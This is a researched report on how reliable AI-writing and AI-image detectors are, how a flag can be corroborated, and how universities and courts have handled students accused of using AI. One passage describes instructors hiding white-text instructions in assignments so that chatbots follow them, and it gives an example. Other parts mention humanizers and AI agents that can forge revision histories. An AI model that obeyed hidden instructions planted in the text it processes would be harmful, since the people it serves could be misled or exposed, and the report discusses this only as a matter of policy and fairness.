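*Fifteen pictures in each column. For Hive's last figure, the audit gives both nine pictures and 73%, which don't match.*

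ScamAI flagged more of the retouched pictures than of the falsified ones. Its co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that small enhancements also leave "the trace of AI editing". Hive and Sightengine flagged fewer than half of the retouched pictures, but they also missed more of the falsified ones than the other tools did. None of the five tools reliably distinguished brightened photographs from falsified ones.

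A brightened photograph shows real people at a real place and time, but software produced some or all of its pixels, so the label "AI-made" is neither true nor false of it. On April 29, 2026, the Scottish National Party held a press event in Edinburgh, and its leader, John Swinney, shared a picture with a brightened billboard and garbled lettering on the signs. According to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*, agency photographs showed a very similar scene with a darker billboard and readable signs. The party said that it had edited the billboard because sunlight obscured it, and that the people were "100% real". It did not directly answer whether it had used AI.

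A watermark doesn't resolve this either. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the fact-checkers its watermark can't show whether AI created a whole picture or modified an existing one.

Ordinary editing software can also trigger an AI label. In 2024 Lawler reported that Meta's "Made with AI" tag had appeared on a basketball photograph shot on film 40 years earlier. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had uploaded it and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the tag. Meta renamed the tag "AI info". In September 2026, an AI label was still appearing on photographs after users removed the background in the design program Canva, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026).

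The benchmarks count partly real pictures as fake. Chandra and colleagues labeled an item fake if AI had made any part of it, and Yu and colleagues counted AI enhancement together with AI generation. A detector that flags a real photograph enhanced with AI is therefore scored as correct, so even a detector with a low published error rate may still flag the work of a photographer who used an AI tool to fix the lighting.

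Detectors often miss small edits that change a picture's meaning. Yu and colleagues matched 20 AI-edited pictures with their originals, and for 17 of the pairs, most detectors judged both versions real. One pair came from a case in China, where someone submitted an edited photograph as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. The edit had removed two parked vehicles, and none of the 24 detectors judged both versions correctly. An accusation of a specific change, such as "AI removed the vehicles" or "AI redrew the billboard", is more useful than "AI-made", because anyone with the original can check it.

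## What could confirm or clear a flag from an AI detector?

Mass spectrometry is a good check on a positive drug screen because it works on a different principle from the antibody screen, the laboratory runs it on the same urine, and chemists have measured its error rate. A method for checking an AI flag should likewise rest on something other than how the finished work looks, bear on the item in dispute, and have a known error rate. It also matters how easily a guilty person could fake the result and which innocent people would fail the check.

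For an ordinary essay, no available method meets all three conditions.

### A second detector

The easiest check is to run the text through a second detector. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 texts written without AI, a false positive rate of 1%. If the second has the same rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will flag about one of those 100. If it shares half of the first detector's mistakes, it will flag 50. Both vendors could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate either way, so the advertised rates don't show how strongly a second flag supports the first.

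Visokay and colleagues measured how often two detectors wrongly flagged the same text, using 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 that they assumed people had written. They compared an open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the wording is. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Essays may be different, because open Pangram's wrong flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

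The same researchers left out the commercial Pangram 4 because the AI text it missed overlapped with what open Pangram missed. On 20,100 old pages written by humans, however, Pangram 4 flagged two and cleared all 1,593 that open Pangram had wrongly flagged. A better detector from the same company can therefore still clear people whose writing a weaker one wrongly flagged.

Combining detectors also helps avoid false flags on images. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran four detectors and a watermark check on 200 old Flickr photographs and 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. At least one method flagged 28% of the real photographs, but two or more flagged only 2%. Requiring two methods to agree lowered the share of AI pictures caught from 98% to 91.5%.

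All the wrong flags came from two of the detectors, which flagged 38 and 22 photographs. They had four in common, about as many as unrelated errors would produce. On a larger set of 2,000 photographs, however, at least two of three detectors agreed on 33 wrong flags, compared with about 19 expected by chance, so some of their errors were shared. Ali also notes that a single detector with a stricter cutoff might do as well, but did not test this.

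The clearest figures on agreement between commercial text detectors come from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles that Pangram had already labeled. Some of the researchers work for Pangram.

| Pangram's label | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Human (500 articles) | 490 | 10 |
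| AI (500 articles) | 108 | 392 |

Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the table shows how often the detectors agree, not how often they are right. An editor who acted only when both detectors agreed would have dropped 108 of the 500 cases. In the study's main collection of 186,507 articles, Pangram labeled about 9,800 as AI-generated. At the 0.08% false positive rate that Russell and colleagues cite, about 140 of those labels would be wrong, or seven in every 500. Requiring agreement would protect most of those seven authors, but it would also clear about a hundred whom Pangram had probably flagged correctly, because GPTZero missed the AI text or judged it differently.

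Detectors agree less when someone has disguised the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* compared Pangram and GPTZero using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for abstracts from 2013–15 and 0.54 for those from 2023–25, counting originals and AI rewrites together. After a humanizer reworded the texts, it fell to 0.20 and 0.22. Kappa was 0.76 in the newspaper comparison.

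Detectors examine only the finished work, so two of them may both flag permitted polishing even if their errors are unrelated. An accuser can also keep trying tools until one flags the work. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest texts and their errors are unrelated, 4.9% of honest texts will get at least one flag.

### Drafts and typing records

Process evidence, such as drafts, notes and version history, shows how someone made the work. It works on a different principle from a detector, and it applies to the disputed text if the last draft matches what was submitted. If an essay grew over two weeks, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, a chatbot probably didn't write it in one go. But nobody has measured how often such records are misleading.

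Revision histories can be forged. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), which argues against using AI detectors in education, points out that AI agents can now write a document and revise it over time, leaving a history that may look just like a person's. But a forger has to plan this, so a convincing history still counts in the writer's favor.

Missing drafts are much weaker evidence. If a student writes on paper, dictates, or pastes from another program, the document's history will show whole paragraphs appearing at once. Bassett and colleagues argue that a missing draft should never count against a student, and that universities must ask in writing for any drafts they want before the work begins. They also warn that students who expect someone to inspect their drafts may write defensively, avoiding any word on a list of supposed AI vocabulary.

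Typing records are more detailed. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) is based on the idea that composing a text takes more planning and revising than writing with assistance, and that this shows in the typing. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), Crossley and colleagues separated composed essays from copied-out ones with 99% accuracy in 2024. The copiers typed in long bursts, with short pauses and few revisions. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes another use at ETS, the organization that runs the GRE. Researchers compared 3,110 pairs of essays by the same test taker with 3,110 pairs by different people, and concluded that typing habits could help confirm who sat the test.

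If a typing check wrongly fails 1% of honest writers, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, it would clear all but one of the 100 wrongly flagged people in the example above. An independent second detector would do as well, but a typing check works on a more clearly different principle. However, Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, concludes that typing rhythm can show that a person typed a text but not that the person composed it. The check also works only if the university was recording everyone's typing before it suspected anyone.

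### Questions and supervised writing

A detector has only the finished essay, but an instructor can also question the student. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or what happens to the argument if an assumption changes, and basing each question on the previous answer. In the earlier lottery example, no detector could determine whether a person or a chatbot had written essay B, but a student who wrote it may answer questions about it very differently from one who had a chatbot write it.

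The value of an interview depends on how often rule-breakers and honest students fail it. In the earlier case, a detector produced 9 right flags and about 10 wrong ones. Suppose 80% of the flagged rule-breakers can't explain their essays, and 10% of the flagged honest students can't either, because they are nervous or have forgotten. Then about seven rule-breakers and one honest student will fail, so 88% of those who fail broke the rule. If 40% of the honest students fail, that figure drops to 64%. Nobody seems to have measured either failure rate.

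Students may pass an interview by carefully studying a chatbot's essay, or stumble over an essay they wrote unaided three months ago. Schnell notes that time pressure, verbal fluency and familiarity with the format all affect the result. This puts anxious students, those who stammer, and those working in a second language at a disadvantage. An interviewer who has just seen "98% AI-generated" may also mistake ordinary hesitation for guilt.

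Even Bassett and colleagues call a student's inability to discuss the work "strong evidence", but they mean in a conversation that is part of the assessment, where the instructor checks whether the student has learned the material. They argue that once an investigation has begun, the student has a right to silence, and using it should not count as an admission.

An instructor can also ask the student to write something new on the same subject under supervision. This is hard to fake, but it measures what the student can do in an hour, not how the student produced the disputed essay. A supervised page about as good as the essay is strong evidence in the student's favor. A weaker page proves little, because honest writers also do worse without several days, a dictionary and a friend's comments.

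The gap is likely to be widest for second-language writers. Isley and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, admissions essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, and that by 2025 these gains were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. A second-language student who had permission to polish an essay with AI, and did only that, could look guilty when the instructor compared the essay with a rough page written under supervision.

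### The writer's older work

People accused of using AI often reply that the detector wrongly flags their natural style. If they have writing from before ChatGPT, anyone can run the same detector on it to test that claim.

In their newspaper study, Russell and colleagues compared older and newer work by ten reporters, each of whom had at least three flagged articles from the summer of 2025. They collected 20,132 of the reporters' articles. Pangram flagged almost none of those from before November 2022, but 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. A reporter's lifelong style can't explain that rise, but an editor, a newsroom tool or phrasing the reporter picked up from chatbots might.

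This test is stronger when there is more old writing to check. If a detector flags none of 100 old articles, it is unlikely to wrongly flag more than about 3% of that writer's work. If it flags none of 20 old essays, the limit is about 14%. The detector may also have trained on published articles, which would make them less reliable as a test. A flag on an old essay is more useful to the accused, since it shows that the detector has wrongly flagged this writer's work before.

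Young writers have less writing from before ChatGPT to offer, because a 19-year-old student today was 15 when it appeared. A dishonest person could also submit someone else's old essay, so the text should come from a source that shows its date and author, such as a school's submission system.

Comparing the style of old and new work by eye is less reliable. Bassett and colleagues point out that a person's writing changes with feedback, subject, illness and experimentation. No agreed standard exists for how much change is suspicious, and staff usually look for differences only after they suspect someone.

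### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite books and articles that don't exist, and a librarian can check a reference without knowing anything about the detector. Such errors are more common in AI text. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled as AI-generated. Those articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain an invented claim as the ones labeled as human-written.

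An invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the essay. The student may have copied it from someone else's bibliography, or used a chatbot only to look for sources. Bassett and colleagues call invented references suggestive but not definitive, and add that submitting them is misconduct whether or not AI was involved. A charge of submitting invented references is easier to prove than a charge of using AI, and fairer to the student, who can answer it by producing the source. Correct citations don't clear a student, since anyone can check a chatbot's references before handing in the work.

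Some instructors plant a similar clue in advance by hiding an instruction in the assignment in tiny white type, such as a request to compare photosynthesis with a baseball championship, and then looking for essays that follow it. A student who wrote the essay alone would have no reason to make that comparison. But a screen reader may read the hidden line aloud to a blind student, who could then follow it in good faith. Bassett and colleagues object that the trick is deceptive and that newer models will learn to avoid it.

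### Human readers

People differ greatly in how well they recognize AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by AI models from 2024. Five of the freelancers often used such models for writing.

| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
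|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five frequent users | 99.3% | 0% |
| Frequent user 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Frequent user 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Frequent user 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Frequent user 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Frequent user 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Four people who did not use AI for writing, average | 56.7% | about 52% |

*The last row covers only the first 60 articles.*

The panel's majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, an AI-written one that it took for human. Voting helps for the same reason that using a second detector does. The five readers wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles on average, but if their errors were unrelated, three or more would wrongly flag the same article only about once in 600 human articles. The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, though with a sample that size, its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 2%.

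A university would find this hard to copy. After one frequent user did well, the researchers recruited the other four readers for their similar experience. The human-written articles came from professional publications such as the Associated Press, whose prose is unlike a first-year student's. Individual readers were also inconsistent. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch, and another missed all 30 AI articles that had been run through a humanizer.

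The people who did not use AI for writing did no better than chance at recognizing AI text, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. An instructor who seldom uses a chatbot and is sure that an essay "sounds like ChatGPT" may be no more accurate.

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 application essays, half of which GPTZero had labeled AI. The researchers didn't know who had written the essays, so they could only measure how well the officers agreed with GPTZero. The officers' AUC was 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. When they thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero agreed 67.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for essays picked at random. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

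Readers look partly at the same features as detectors. The frequent users most often pointed to words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and to formulaic sentences. A panel might therefore repeat some of a detector's mistakes, and no study has measured how many. Bassett and colleagues note that some staff paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether it wrote it, but language models can't recognize their own output.

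### Watermarks

A watermark comes closest to the chemist's second test. Schnell cites a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word to split its vocabulary into favored and unfavored words, then chooses favored words more often. Someone who doesn't know the key will pick favored words about as often as chance predicts. If half the vocabulary is favored, their 200-word passage will contain about 100 favored words, and the chance of 140 or more is about one in a hundred million.

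That error rate comes from arithmetic, so it depends very little on whether the writer is a native speaker or relies on set phrases. The test also examines the disputed text itself, but it misses many cases. It works only if the developer added a watermark and someone with the key will run the check, and rewriting the text can remove the signal. A student can also choose a model that has no watermark, so failing to find one doesn't clear anyone. A detected watermark proves only that the model produced much of the wording.

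Image watermarks behave the same way. Ali ran OpenAI's checking tool on the 400 test images to look for SynthID, the watermark OpenAI adds to its pictures. The tool found the mark in none of the 200 real photographs, so the true false positive rate is probably below 2%. But it found the mark in only 36 of the 200 AI pictures. Those had all appeared on X in the last days of April 2026, while OpenAI was still introducing the watermark. The tool found the mark in none of the 145 posted before April 25 and in 36 of the 55 posted from then on.

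### Original files, other pictures and signed records

A photographer accused of using AI has better ways to answer the accusation than a writer, because a real scene leaves evidence outside the picture. The original camera file and the frames taken before and after it let an expert compare the published version with its source and identify any changes. Other people's pictures of the same event are stronger evidence because the accused didn't make them. Footage from other sources confirmed the café video of Netanyahu, and agency photographs showed what had changed in the Scottish National Party's picture.

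No one has measured error rates for comparing a flagged photo with neighboring frames or with other cameras' pictures of the same event, but each additional camera makes a forgery harder. A forger would have to make the neighboring frames agree in light, shadow and movement, and can't add pictures to a news agency's archive. These comparisons help least when the accused person was the only witness to the event or kept only a compressed copy on their phone.

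Signed provenance records are meant to establish a file's origin before anyone questions it. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin and edits, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. The record is easy to lose. In Ali's test, none of the 200 AI pictures still had one, because X strips such data when users upload a file. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a file is AI-generated.

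Schnell adds that a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. A camera that signs its files will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. A signed record from a camera is still good evidence for a photographer, particularly alongside other frames, but this kind of evidence favors people who can afford recent equipment.

### The argument that nobody can verify a flag

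Bassett and colleagues reject most of these checks in principle, because in a real case nobody knows the text's origin, so nobody can find out whether that particular flag was right. Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* repeats this point.

They also argue that what staff call corroboration is confirmation bias. Someone who has seen the flag looks for dashes, tidy lists and changes of style, finds them, and overlooks evidence against it. A second detector only adds another result of the same kind, and they compare agreement among detectors to a consensus of phrenologists. A confession doesn't prove the detector right either, since a frightened student may confess to end the matter. They conclude that no combination of such evidence can show that misconduct is more likely than not, because a person could have written any text that AI produces and nobody knows how common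 AI use is in a class.

The best reply comes from Schnell, who agrees that the finished text can't settle who wrote it but argues that an investigator can gather evidence from outside the text. Watermarks, dated drafts and answers to unexpected questions don't depend on whether a detector flagged the essay. Such evidence can settle some cases outright, as when the student produces the chatbot conversation containing the essay.

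The claim that the base rate is unknowable is also too strong. A university can set a ceiling on its share of wrong flags:

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false positive rate ÷ share of all work flagged

If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 20% of a university's coursework, at most 5% of its flags are wrong, but if it flags only 2%, up to half may be wrong. In the 2025 admissions data, a flag alone made AI writing far more likely than not. This calculation needs a false positive rate measured on the same kind of work, and nobody has published one for coursework.

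Several pieces of weak evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a flag has a 48% chance of being right, and the student then does badly in an interview, a result four times as common among rule-breakers as among honest students. The chance rises to 79%. Another result of the same strength from an unrelated source raises it to 94%. Evidence doesn't strengthen the case if it repeats what the detector already measured. Tidy paragraphs, words from a list of supposed AI vocabulary, and a colleague's impression of the style all do this.

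Suspecting that an essay is AI-written can also bias the person checking it. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after accounting for the quality of the essays and the applicants' backgrounds. One remedy is to avoid telling the checker which essay was flagged, for example by mixing it with unflagged essays from the same class. Checking whether a cited article exists needs less protection against bias because it leaves little room for judgment.

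A confession needs the same care as an admission under the drug-testing rules. For example, a student who admits to using a grammar checker has not admitted to having a chatbot write the essay.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Different principle from the detector | Examines the disputed item | Error rate known | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a sound design | Can convict |
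| Invented citation | Yes | Yes | Not as a sign of AI | Can convict, of inventing a source |
| Original file or other pictures | Yes | Yes | No | Can convict or clear |
| Interview | Yes | Indirectly | No | Can clear; failure supports a charge |
| Another detector | Partly | Yes | Not for errors shared on essays | Can clear; agreement supports a charge |
| Panel of experienced readers | Partly | Yes | One experiment | Can clear; agreement supports a charge |
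| Drafts and typing records | Yes | Yes | Only for typing, in experiments | Can only clear |
| Supervised writing | Yes | No | No | Can only clear |
| Detector run on older work | No | No | Depends on how much old work exists | Can only clear |
| Signed camera record | Yes | Yes | No | Can only clear |
| One reader's impression | No | Yes | Often near chance | Neither |
| Missing drafts, watermark or signed record | – | – | – | Neither |

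"Convict" here means to establish a fact about the work, such as that a model produced the wording, that a source doesn't exist, or that someone removed two vehicles from a photograph. Whether the work breaks a rule depends on what the rule says. The methods that can only clear people favor those who happened to keep drafts, old essays or original files. An honest writer who kept nothing has to rely on the interview, whose error rate is unknown.

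## What do schools and universities have to show before they punish a student?

To punish a student for using AI, most universities must find it more likely than not that the student broke the rule. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or a preponderance of the evidence in the United States. It is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. Judges who later review a university's decision mostly ask whether it followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis, and rarely try to find out who wrote the essay.

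### From a flag to a penalty

An instructor usually sees the detector's score next to the submitted paper, in the software that checks for plagiarism. If the score or the prose looks suspicious, the instructor talks to the student and may report the case to the academic integrity office. An officer there often decides minor cases from the written file, while a panel hears serious ones. Penalties range from a warning or a workshop to a failing grade, suspension or expulsion. The student can appeal within the university, then go to court or, in some countries, to an ombudsman.

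Universities differ most in what they do after a detector flags a student's work and before they charge the student. According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, staff may ask a flagged student to explain how the argument developed and which sources it used, or to hand over drafts and notes. Staff at the University of Canberra who doubt that work is authentic can call the student to a "Learning Validation Conversation", which tests whether the student has learned what the assignment was meant to teach. That partly avoids the question of authorship, since a student who can't explain the material hasn't shown that they learned it, whoever wrote the text.

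Students often face part of the penalty before anyone has decided their case. Y94 (2025) describes Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student at Australian Catholic University, whose investigation lasted six months. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026) describes a first-year student at Louisiana State University who was still waiting for a hearing on a flag she called false. At Melbourne, according to the student union UMSU, one student learned of the accusation four months after handing in the essay, by which time notes may have been lost and details forgotten. Under the transport drug-testing rules, by contrast, a driver normally keeps working until a physician has heard her side.

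UTS (2026) reports on a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities and describes extreme anxiety among those who had faced a formal misconduct investigation. The survey covered misconduct in general, so it doesn't show whether AI cases are worse than others.

### What "more likely than not" means for a flag

How often a detector's flags are right depends on what share of students broke the rule. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* concludes that because a university can't measure that share, it can't tell whether a flag meets the standard of proof.

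But a flagged paper can have a 50% chance of being a violation even when very few students cheat. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest papers and catches 90% of AI-written ones, a flag is more likely right than wrong once about 1.1% of the papers break the rule, and few instructors would guess that the share in their class is lower. If 50 of 1,000 papers break the rule, the detector flags 45 of those and 9 or 10 honest ones, so each flagged paper has an 83% chance of being a violation. A panel that punished every flagged author would meet the standard of proof each time, but it would also punish 9 or 10 innocent people.

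The balance of probabilities therefore protects students poorly from a detector's mistakes. It protects students with unusual prose even less, because the 1% false-positive rate is an average. If the detector wrongly flags half of one student's honest work, a flag in the same class leaves only about a 9% chance that this student broke the rule, and the panel can't tell from the score whether it is judging such a student. Many universities respond with a rule that a detector's score can't be the only evidence.

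### Turnitin's advice and how universities follow it

Turnitin, which sells the most widely used detector, gives the same advice. Its *Using the AI Writing Report* warns instructors that the model may misidentify human writing and should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The software does not accept documents with fewer than 300 words of prose, and does not reliably handle bullet points, tables or annotated bibliographies. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends using the score to start a conversation and not as a punishment.

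Washington State University had such a rule, and some of its instructors broke it. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told staff that 33% of the hearing board's AI cases from 2023 to 2025 had ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector result without other evidence. The board cleared those students, but only after a formal accusation and a hearing. The figure covers only cases that reached the board, so it would not include a student who accepted a zero to avoid a hearing.

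The rule against punishing a student on a detector score alone is also easy to satisfy, because an instructor can add a second detector or a remark that the essay "sounds like ChatGPT". Requiring evidence from outside the text, such as invented sources or a failed interview, would protect students better than requiring more than one piece of evidence.

### Public and private universities in American law

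An American university's duties to an accused student depend partly on who runs it. Public universities are part of the state, so they must follow the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about short suspensions from public schools, the Supreme Court required notice of the charge and, if the student denies it, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. Longer punishments may require more. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Court required less when a university dismisses someone for poor academic work, because that decision rests on the faculty's expert judgment. AI cases fall somewhere in between, because whether a student used a chatbot is a question of fact, but universities often rely on graders' judgment of the writing to answer it.

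The Constitution doesn't bind private universities, so their students rely on state law and on the promises in the student handbook, which many courts treat as terms of a contract. In New York, a student can ask a judge to annul a private university's decision if it is arbitrary or breaks the university's own rules. California requires private schools to give "fair procedure", which the law firm LCW describes as notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond. Federal laws against disability and race discrimination cover both public and private universities if they take federal money.

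### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, and belonged to a support program for students with autism. In November 2024 he handed in an essay for a world civilization course that he had worked on with one of the program's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met with him three days later and reported him for using AI.

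According to the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze's report cited a Turnitin score of 100%. It also recorded that Newby denied that AI fabricated the essay but said he used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby responded with results from two other detectors his parents had run, both of which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

On December 3 the university's integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, wrote to Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for classes. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to review the file and make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student objected again. Newby appealed, and two days later Lacombe turned him down, writing that a group of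 faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

Marber annulled the finding on January 28, 2026. Oelze's email undermined the charge, and Adelphi's code entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, which he had not had. Lacombe had also not considered the two favorable detector results, and he had handled both the original case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and drop the sanction, but Newby did not get the tuition refund he had requested.

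News and legal accounts differ on what Newby won. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* opens by saying that the court found he had not used AI. Marber made no such finding and considered only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. The law firm Steptoe emphasizes that the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, but the same order also granted Newby's petition. The penalties in the decision are the zero, the workshop and the threatened block on registration. Expulsion came up only because his parents had learned that a second offense could lead to it.

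Newby's favorable results from two other detectors were weak evidence, because detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text. But an officer who accepts one detector's score as proof has no good reason to ignore the other two. The ruling comes from a trial court, which New York calls a Supreme Court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

### Yang and the University of Minnesota

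Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but no AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected him of using AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that one of them entered the exam questions into an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides questioned witnesses.

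The panel concluded unanimously that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and ordered his expulsion. Yang later complained that the panel had admitted an AI-probability score over his objection, but it did not rely on detector evidence. It pointed to irrelevant sources in his answers, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI writing.

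Some of those reasons are stronger than others. Anyone reading the record can check whether a source is irrelevant or whether testimony changed. Graders' ability to recognize AI writing is harder to trust unless it has been tested, since the freelancers in Russell and colleagues' experiment ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Similar answers from a chatbot are weak evidence when an exam question has a standard answer. Gizmodo also reports that a year earlier Yang had handed in homework containing an instruction to rewrite the text "like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning.

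On February 2, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion. The judges asked whether the university had followed its procedures and whether substantial evidence supported its finding. That standard is easier to meet than if the judges had to decide for themselves that Yang had cheated. They noted that he had known about the AI evidence for months and had received a full hearing. A federal judge had already dismissed a separate suit in October 2025. According to LCW, that judge found that Yang had received due process through notice, an advocate, the chance to present evidence and an appeal, and that he had sued before using all his remedies under state law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he may file again. Some of his other suits were still open in February 2026.

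Judges have treated schools in much the same way. In *Harris v. Adams*, parents sued officials at Hingham High School, a public school in Massachusetts, after it punished their son for using AI in a history project. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that in November 2024 a judge refused to raise his grade or clear his detention, finding that the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke its policy. Turnitin had flagged the project, but the teacher had better evidence. The project cited books that don't exist, and the document's history showed about 52 minutes of work, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The ruling came early in the case and did not end it.

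### The suits against Yale and Michigan

Thierry Rignol was an executive MBA student at Yale, a private university, when a teaching assistant flagged his exam in 2024, the only one of 72 to draw suspicion. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026), a professor ran his answers through GPTZero, which rated several of them as likely AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's and that Rignol had done badly on the question where AI was least useful. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write such a long, polished exam in four hours, but did not test whether it was possible. Rignol, a native French speaker, replied that GPTZero was biased against people like him.

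Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word document behind his PDF, but he did not explain until the hearing in November that he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file within an hour and asked to bring in his laptop the following week. That evening Yale's Honor Committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without ruling on AI use. Later that month it also found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

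An obstruction charge is much easier to prove than AI use because the emails themselves are evidence. It also resembles the drug-testing rule that treats an adulterated sample as a refusal. But a confused student can be punished as easily as one who is hiding something, and the committee reached its decision hours after receiving the file it had sought for three months. At a later hearing, though, a judge doubted that a cooperative person would take so long to mention having used a different program.

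Rignol sued in February 2025 for breach of contract, discrimination and emotional distress, among other claims, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. In May 2025 the court refused to reinstate him while the case went on. It found that he had not shown the kind of injury that justifies an injunction, because reinstatement would not exonerate him or undo the damage to his reputation, according to Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). In November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit, according to *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (Steele, 2025). In August 2026 the case was still far from trial, and no court had ruled on whether he used AI.

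The suit against the University of Michigan is at an even earlier stage. The university put a student on disciplinary probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay after finding that she had used AI in course papers. She has generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that instructors could mistake writing traits linked to her disabilities for AI. Because Michigan is public, she can claim that it violated due process as well as disability law. Reason reports that the judge ruled in July 2026 only that she could not sue anonymously. The court has not yet weighed the university's evidence or her explanation. If the case continues, it may produce some of the first evidence on whether such traits affect accusations, which the published detector studies have not measured.

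### England, Wales and Australia

Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's internal procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Like the American judges, the ombudsman mainly considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, and does not usually decide whether the charge is true. Under its guidance on disciplinary cases, the burden of proof is on the university, and students should not have to disprove the allegation. A university reverses that burden if it flags an essay and then tells the student to prove who wrote it.

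Australia's regulator, TEQSA, allows detectors but advises universities not to rely on them alone, according to the job site Academic Jobs. Bergin (2025) reported for ABC News that Australian Catholic University had accused about 6,000 students of academic misconduct in 2024, most often of using AI, and that many of them had done nothing wrong. NDTV, summarizing her article, describes the figure as nearly 6,000 cases, 90% of them about AI, and says that the cases rested on the detector's report and that students had to prove their innocence.

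Integrity officers asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and their complete internet search histories, according to Dataconomy. A paramedic student objected that the staff were "not police" and had no warrant. A clean search history on a laptop can't rule out that the student used a chatbot on a phone, so a student who complied would have given up a good deal of privacy without proving their innocence.

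Some later accounts treated the 6,000 as a count of false accusations. Y94 reports that Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. If the 6,000 and the quarter were both right, that would be about 1,500 dismissals. That number would not show how many students were innocent, because a university can dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence and punish an honest student who kept no notes. Australian Catholic University (2025) had announced in March 2025 that it would turn off the AI indicator from March 17, as a pilot.

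### Why universities switched detection off

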